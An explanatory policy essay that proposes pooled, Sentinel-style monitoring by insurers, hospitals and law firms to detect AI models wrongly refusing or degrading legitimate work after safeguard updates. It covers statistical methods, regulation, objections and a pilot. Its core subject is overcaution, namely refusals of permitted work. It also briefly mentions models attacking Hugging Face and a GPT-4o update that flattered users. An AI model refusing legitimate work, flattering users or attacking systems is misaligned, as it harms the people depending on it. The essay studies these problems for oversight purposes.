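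## Whether deployers could run such a system for AI

Insurers, hospitals and law firms that use the same AI models could pool their test results, much as Sentinel combines results from American hospitals and insurers. Together, they could detect smaller losses than any could alone. A deployer with a fixed test panel of about 200 requests can barely detect a rise in refusals from 1 to 6 per cent. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,315 requests, and twelve such deployers would have 2,400 between them. The gain would be somewhat smaller in practice, because requests from one firm tend to resemble each other.

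Pooling would also help find the cause. If only one of the twelve sees more refusals, it should check its own instructions and settings first. If all twelve do, the provider or the host has probably changed something.

### From medicines to models

| Part of the system | For a medicine | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The drug, the dose and the dates | The model ID, platform, region, filter settings, instructions and fallback model, with dates |
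| Event | A reaction | A refusal, fallback, truncation, degraded answer or wrong classification |
| Reporter | Doctors, patients and manufacturers | Professionals and the deployer's software |
| Denominator | People who took the drug | Legitimate requests that the deployer sent |
| Investigator | The regulator | Nobody yet |

Exposure is harder to record for a model than for a medicine. In August 2026, for example, two law firms reporting the same Anthropic model ID could have had different safeguards because they used different platforms. Each record therefore needs the platform and the date as well as the ID. Even then, the group will miss some changes because nobody announces them.

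Deployers can find the denominator more easily than drug regulators, who often don't know how many people took a medicine. A deployer's software can log every request. The log doesn't show which requests were legitimate, but staff can estimate the share by labelling a random sample.

Software can also do much of the reporting, because it can count refusal markers and fallbacks without anyone filling in a form. These events therefore need not go unreported as often as side effects do. A person still has to notice a vague answer or a wrong label. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

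An investigator would have to piece together information from several companies. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, explain that the company behind an application receives its users' data, and that the host also processes this data but is often expected by customers to keep it private. The deployer knows what its staff were trying to do, the host knows its filters, and the developer knows its training and classifiers. A group of deployers could only ask for this information, without the power a drug regulator has to demand it from a manufacturer.

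Testing whether a change caused a problem is much easier with AI than with drugs, because an insurer can send the same claim to the old and new versions on the same afternoon, while a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. The insurer can also go back to the old version to see whether the problem disappears, then return to the new one to see whether it comes back. Doctors can rarely justify giving a drug again after a serious reaction. The insurer must repeat the test often enough to rule out random variation, and must finish before the provider retires the old version, which may be only 60 days after the notice.

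Losses in quality are hardest to find when the answers still look normal. Heart attacks among patients who took rofecoxib were hard to link to the drug for a similar reason: heart attacks were already common enough that no single case looked suspicious. Models also write vague summaries for reasons unrelated to safeguards, so only a comparison of many graded answers can show that an update made vagueness more frequent.

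Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to reporting AI problems than to reporting drug reactions. A doctor can describe a rash without revealing who had it, but the wording of a request may be what triggered the safeguard, so a deployer that removes the sensitive details may also remove the evidence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that isolated stores of data may limit monitoring across healthcare organisations, and that user complaints are unlikely to be enough on their own.

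### A comparison between deployers

Suppose a provider releases a new version in March. Ten insurers switch to it and ten keep the old one. All twenty record how often the model refuses legitimate requests in their everyday work:

| Group | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers that switched | 1% | 6% | +5 points |
| Insurers that did not | 1% | 1.5% | +0.5 points |

Something raised refusals slightly even at the insurers that changed nothing. To estimate the effect of the switch, the analysts subtract that rise:

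effect of switching = (6% − 1%) − (1.5% − 1%) = 4.5 percentage points

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. If the insurers that switched send 100,000 legitimate requests a month, the model now refuses 6,000 of them. The analysts attribute 4,500 of those refusals to the switch and 500 to whatever affected everyone. The model would have refused the other 1,000 at its rate before the release.

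The estimate is right only if the two groups' refusal rates would have changed in the same way without the switch. Analysts can check whether the rates rose and fell together in earlier months, but that doesn't guarantee they would have in April. The insurers that switched may have wanted a stronger model because they were expanding into injury claims, which would have raised their refusals anyway. Comparing injury claims only with injury claims would remove some of this bias. Choosing at random which insurers switch first would be better still.

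Changes to safeguards can also affect the insurers that stay with the old version. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure and data. If the provider tightened a classifier on both versions in March, the subtraction would remove its effect, and 4.5 points would understate the total loss from safeguards. If the tighter classifier applied only to the platform most switching insurers use, the analysts would wrongly attribute its effect to the new version. They should therefore compare insurers on the same platform where they can.

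The number of insurers matters more than the number of requests. Suppose the change in refusals has a standard deviation of 3 points among insurers that switched and 1 point among the rest. With ten insurers in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from about 2.3 to 6.7 points. With three in each group, it runs from about −2 to 11, so the switch might have had no effect. Collecting more requests from the same six insurers would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between insurers.

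An average loss of 4.5 points can also hide a much larger loss in one type of work. If injury claims make up a tenth of the work and nothing else changed, refusals of injury claims rose by 45 points. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in vaccine monitoring in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Early case reports suggested that heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was a general problem, but later analysis indicated that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think splitting the reports by group from the start would have revealed this sooner.

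While both versions are available, running the panel on both on the same day gives better evidence about refusals than comparing deployers, because the requests are identical. The comparison between deployers is useful after the provider has withdrawn the old version. It can also measure effects that a panel can't, such as a rise in the minutes staff spend on each claim.

### Separating safety training from other causes

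The 4.5 points are the effect of the whole release, which may include new safety training, new classifiers and many other changes. Further tests can narrow down the cause.

| Test | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Check each refusal for a marker | A marker points to a classifier, and a plain apology to training or instructions |
| Run both versions with the old and the new instructions | Refusals that appear only with the new instructions depend on them |
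| Set the host's filter to report without blocking | Refusals that disappear came from the filter |
| Run the same weights without the classifiers | Refusals that remain came from training or instructions |
| Send ordinary requests of similar difficulty | If these get worse too, the model has probably declined in general |

Counting markers alone can overstate how many refusals the classifiers cause, because when a classifier blocks a request, the model's own response is never seen. Suppose the new version refuses 60 requests on a panel of 1,000, of which 45 carry a classifier's marker and 15 are plain apologies. Without the classifiers, the same model refuses 18. Those 18 are the 15 plain apologies and three of the 45 blocked requests, so removing the classifiers would restore only 42 answers.

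Few deployers can run that test on a leading commercial model. Anthropic's Mythos access programmes cover security and biology, so an insurer would have to ask Anthropic to run the panel.

If refusals rise while the model ID and its weights stay fixed, new training can't be the cause, and a classifier, the host or the software that routes requests is more likely. If the deployer runs an open model on its own computers, there may be no outside classifier, which leaves training, the instructions and the deployer's own software as possible causes.

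It is much harder to separate the effects of safety training from those of other training in the same release. A new version may write more plain-text refusals because of its safety training, or because it now follows a cautious instruction more literally. The panel's ordinary requests help a little, since results that get worse only on the sensitive requests suggest a safety change. For stronger evidence, the provider would have to run the panel on copies of the model saved before and after safety training. It could share only the counts and keep the copies and their answers private.

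The old version also has to be kept long enough for someone to test it. The EU AI Act sets a useful precedent by requiring a provider, after a serious incident, to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers could voluntarily keep an old model and its original classifiers available to investigators until questions about it are settled.

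### What exists in 2026

No existing system would reliably record a refusal of legitimate work. Most of them look for harm, and a refusal usually costs someone time.

Public incident databases come closest to the voluntary reports that drug regulators collect. The AI Incident Database accepts events that harm, or nearly harm, people, property or the environment, which could include a refusal that delayed a patient's treatment but not a refused claims summary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) searches the news for cases of actual harm. The AIAAIC Repository has a looser definition that covers publicly known disruptions or losses, so the refusals that Hugging Face encountered might fit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases lack the activity logs and system details an investigator needs, so they would not help much with attribution.

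In aviation and other dangerous industries, organisations also collect reports of near misses, which reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also list as unsolved whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of the same model counts as one incident or many, a problem that applies directly to safeguards.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health or property. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a significant drop in accuracy or a temporary outage is an incident or malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act. In one of the Commission's examples, a doctor misses a condition because a system wrongly rated the patient as low risk. A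 safeguard that made a model understate symptoms could therefore trigger the duty if the patient came to serious harm, but a refusal that only delays a claims handler by ten minutes could not. Some wrongful blocks may not even be malfunctions in the Commission's sense, because a classifier with a deliberate safety margin is working as intended when it blocks some legitimate requests.

The duty also applies to little so far. Article 73 formally took effect on August 2, 2026, but according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

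Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) notes that OpenAI told European regulators about its models' attack on Hugging Face, but argues that future incidents may not be reportable. The refusals Hugging Face met while investigating the attack would have been reportable only if they had led to serious harm. Laws in California and New York cover "critical safety incidents", such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. A refusal fits none of the four parts of their shared definition.

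Rules for medical devices are the most promising, but they cover few products. A general assistant that a doctor uses to write letters, for example, will often not be a medical device. EU law defines an incident with a device to include any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance". A diagnostic product that became less accurate after a safeguard update could meet that definition even if nobody was harmed, although manufacturers do not have to report every incident. In the United States, only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

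The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have also issued guidance that includes voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes software that would produce such reports, each tied to an exact version, whenever a monitor stops a risky action by a clinical AI system. The version records would help with attribution. But if the monitor wrongly stopped a harmless action, the report would still record it as a danger averted.

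Providers already hold far more data than any of these systems. They can count every block by their classifiers, and Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations to show how people use Claude. With such data, a provider could see that blocks had doubled in medicine. But it can't tell from its logs whether each blocked person had a legitimate purpose, and it decides what to publish.

Of the proposals for new systems, the one by Dai and colleagues fits deployers best. They propose that users of an AI system report bad experiences to an administrator, who looks for patterns and acts on them. In one of their examples, a hospital uses software that writes up appointments, and it collects clinicians' edits and reports of errors. The hospital can then send feedback to the vendor and guidance to its staff. A refusal or a vague note would count if a clinician thought it worth reporting. Dai and colleagues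 know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

They also explain why someone has to analyse the reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has followed from the complaints as a whole. Microsoft's support forum works similarly. JDA, Müller and Mujtaba each got replies about their own problem, but apparently nobody counted how many others had it.

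Public complaints sometimes get a problem fixed without such a system. In April 2025, users complained online that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But that problem affected nearly everyone and made entertaining posts, unlike a problem such as slightly vaguer psychiatric notes.

Two other proposals would need changes before they could catch off-target effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends an adverse event system modelled on drug and vaccine reporting and open to developers and downstream users. Deployers could use it if its rules counted a loss of useful work as an adverse event. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts pharmacovigilance to AI and would pass findings to regulators based on severity, not raw counts. That suits rare disasters, but regulators would never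 hear about thousands of minor refusals.

### Objections

The work would take professionals' time. If two people each label a panel of 200 requests, at three minutes per request, the labels take 20 hours. If two people each grade 150 pairs of answers, at five minutes per pair, that takes another 25 hours for every release. A large insurer could spare the time, but a two-doctor practice could not and would have to rely on results from similar practices.

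Someone also has to pay for the coordinator. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right. Deployers have less reason than providers to hide wrongful refusals, but they may overcount them by labelling doubtful requests as legitimate, so people from outside the group should check a sample of the labels.

Patients and claimants have not agreed to let a consortium read their files. Sentinel's design would largely solve this problem, because each deployer runs the same program on its own records and returns only counts, leaving out very small ones. Sharing the files with names removed would not protect privacy well enough, since researchers have recovered personal information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. Because investigators would see only counts, they couldn't read the requests that failed. They would also need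 a shared set of invented requests, written by professionals to resemble the real ones.

Competition law also restricts what competing insurers can tell each other about prices, costs and business plans, and even request volumes by type of claim could show where a rival is growing. An independent coordinator could keep each member's figures secret and publish only combined refusal rates. Each insurer should then decide alone whether to change provider, because an agreement to drop one together could be a more serious legal problem than sharing refusal rates.

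Some deployers will fear lawsuits, because a hospital that reports that its software left injuries out of patients' notes creates evidence against itself. American pilots can report mistakes without fear of disciplinary action except in cases of gross negligence, and *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) recommends learning from that system for AI incidents in finance. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that incident reporting under the EU AI Act would improve if it followed aviation in separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. Only a legislature can protect deployers' reports from a court, even if deployers promise each other confidentiality.

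Providers have mixed incentives. They would get realistic examples of false positives, which are useful for retraining a classifier, and Anthropic consulted outside experts for its August biology update. But they would also face public comparisons they don't control. A provider might tune its safeguards to the panel, as it could to any benchmark. Deployers can't hide the panel from the company that processes it, though they can mix it with ordinary traffic and replace some of the requests each year. They also can't make a provider explain a change, since no law requires providers to investigate a rise in refusals.

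The most serious objection is that the system could weaken safeguards that the public needs. A published table of refusal rates would reward the provider that blocks least, so a provider could rank first by switching off its classifiers. It would help to publish each model's failures to refuse harmful requests alongside its wrongful refusals, and to add a separate column for work that a provider blocks on purpose, such as dual-use biology. But an insurer's panel can't show how often a classifier stops someone from making a weapon, and a small reduction in that risk may justify many refused claims summaries. The group should therefore report the losses and leave the choice of threshold to people who can see both the losses and the risk.

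If the group published pairs of requests in which one wording failed and another succeeded, attackers could learn from them how to get past the safeguard. The group can instead publish rates by profession and version, and send the wording only to the provider, as security researchers do with software flaws. Outsiders would then be unable to check the results. This drawback matters in security and biology, but it is smaller for consumer health questions, where Adiniaev and colleagues published every question with its result.

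### Simpler options

| Option | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of every safeguard change | When a loss may have begun | Does not measure the loss |
| The provider's own professional panels | Which component caused a loss | The provider chooses the questions and the results it publishes |
| One deployer's panel | Losses in that deployer's work | Too small to detect modest changes |
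| A shared system | Smaller losses, and how widely they occur | Expensive, with little access to the provider's internals |

Change notices should come first, because they take little effort and make every other option more useful. A notice could give the date, the platforms, the subject area and whether the provider expects more or fewer false positives. Anthropic has published most of this for some updates without revealing how to evade the safeguards. But a provider can't warn of effects it hasn't noticed, and notices don't help with changes that a host makes silently.

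A provider's own panel would be the best way to tell whether a change came from the model or the classifiers, since only the provider can run a new model with its old classifiers. Professional bodies could write the requests, and an outside auditor could confirm that the provider published all the results. If providers agreed to this, deployers might not need a shared system to track refusals by commercial models. They would still need one to find degraded answers in real work, to compare hosts' filters, and to check on providers that refused to take part.

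### A minimal pilot

In a pilot, twelve insurers could test how one pinned version of one model, on one host, handles injury claims. Each insurer would prepare 200 legitimate requests that kept the descriptions of injuries, plus 50 ordinary claims for comparison and 20 requests the model should refuse. A university group would supply the test program. The insurers would run it themselves and return only counts of answers, refusals, fallbacks and truncations, along with the errors graders found in a sample.

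The pilot should plant its own changes rather than wait for a real safeguard change, because nobody outside the provider would know whether one had occurred. It would have eight rounds, two weeks apart. Before each round, a person outside the analysis team would toss a coin and change nothing if it landed tails. If it landed heads, that person would secretly alter the test set-up at six randomly chosen insurers, either by tightening the host's filter or by adding an overcautious instruction.

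The planted changes should be about as large as the losses the system needs to find, such as a rise in refusals from 1 to 3 per cent. The six altered insurers would together have 1,200 requests, more than the roughly 765 that the formula requires. Like safety training, the instruction would produce refusals without a marker, but it would not show whether the analysts could recognise a real change in training. A later round could test that with two open models that differ only in their safety training.

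After each round, the analysts would use the combined results to decide what, if anything, had changed. Each insurer would answer the same question using only its own results.

The pilot would have failed if, in more than one of the eight rounds, the analysts had been wrong about whether there was a change. Someone guessing would get at least seven rounds right only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The pilot would also have failed if the insurers had done just as well on their own, since they would then have no reason to share their results.
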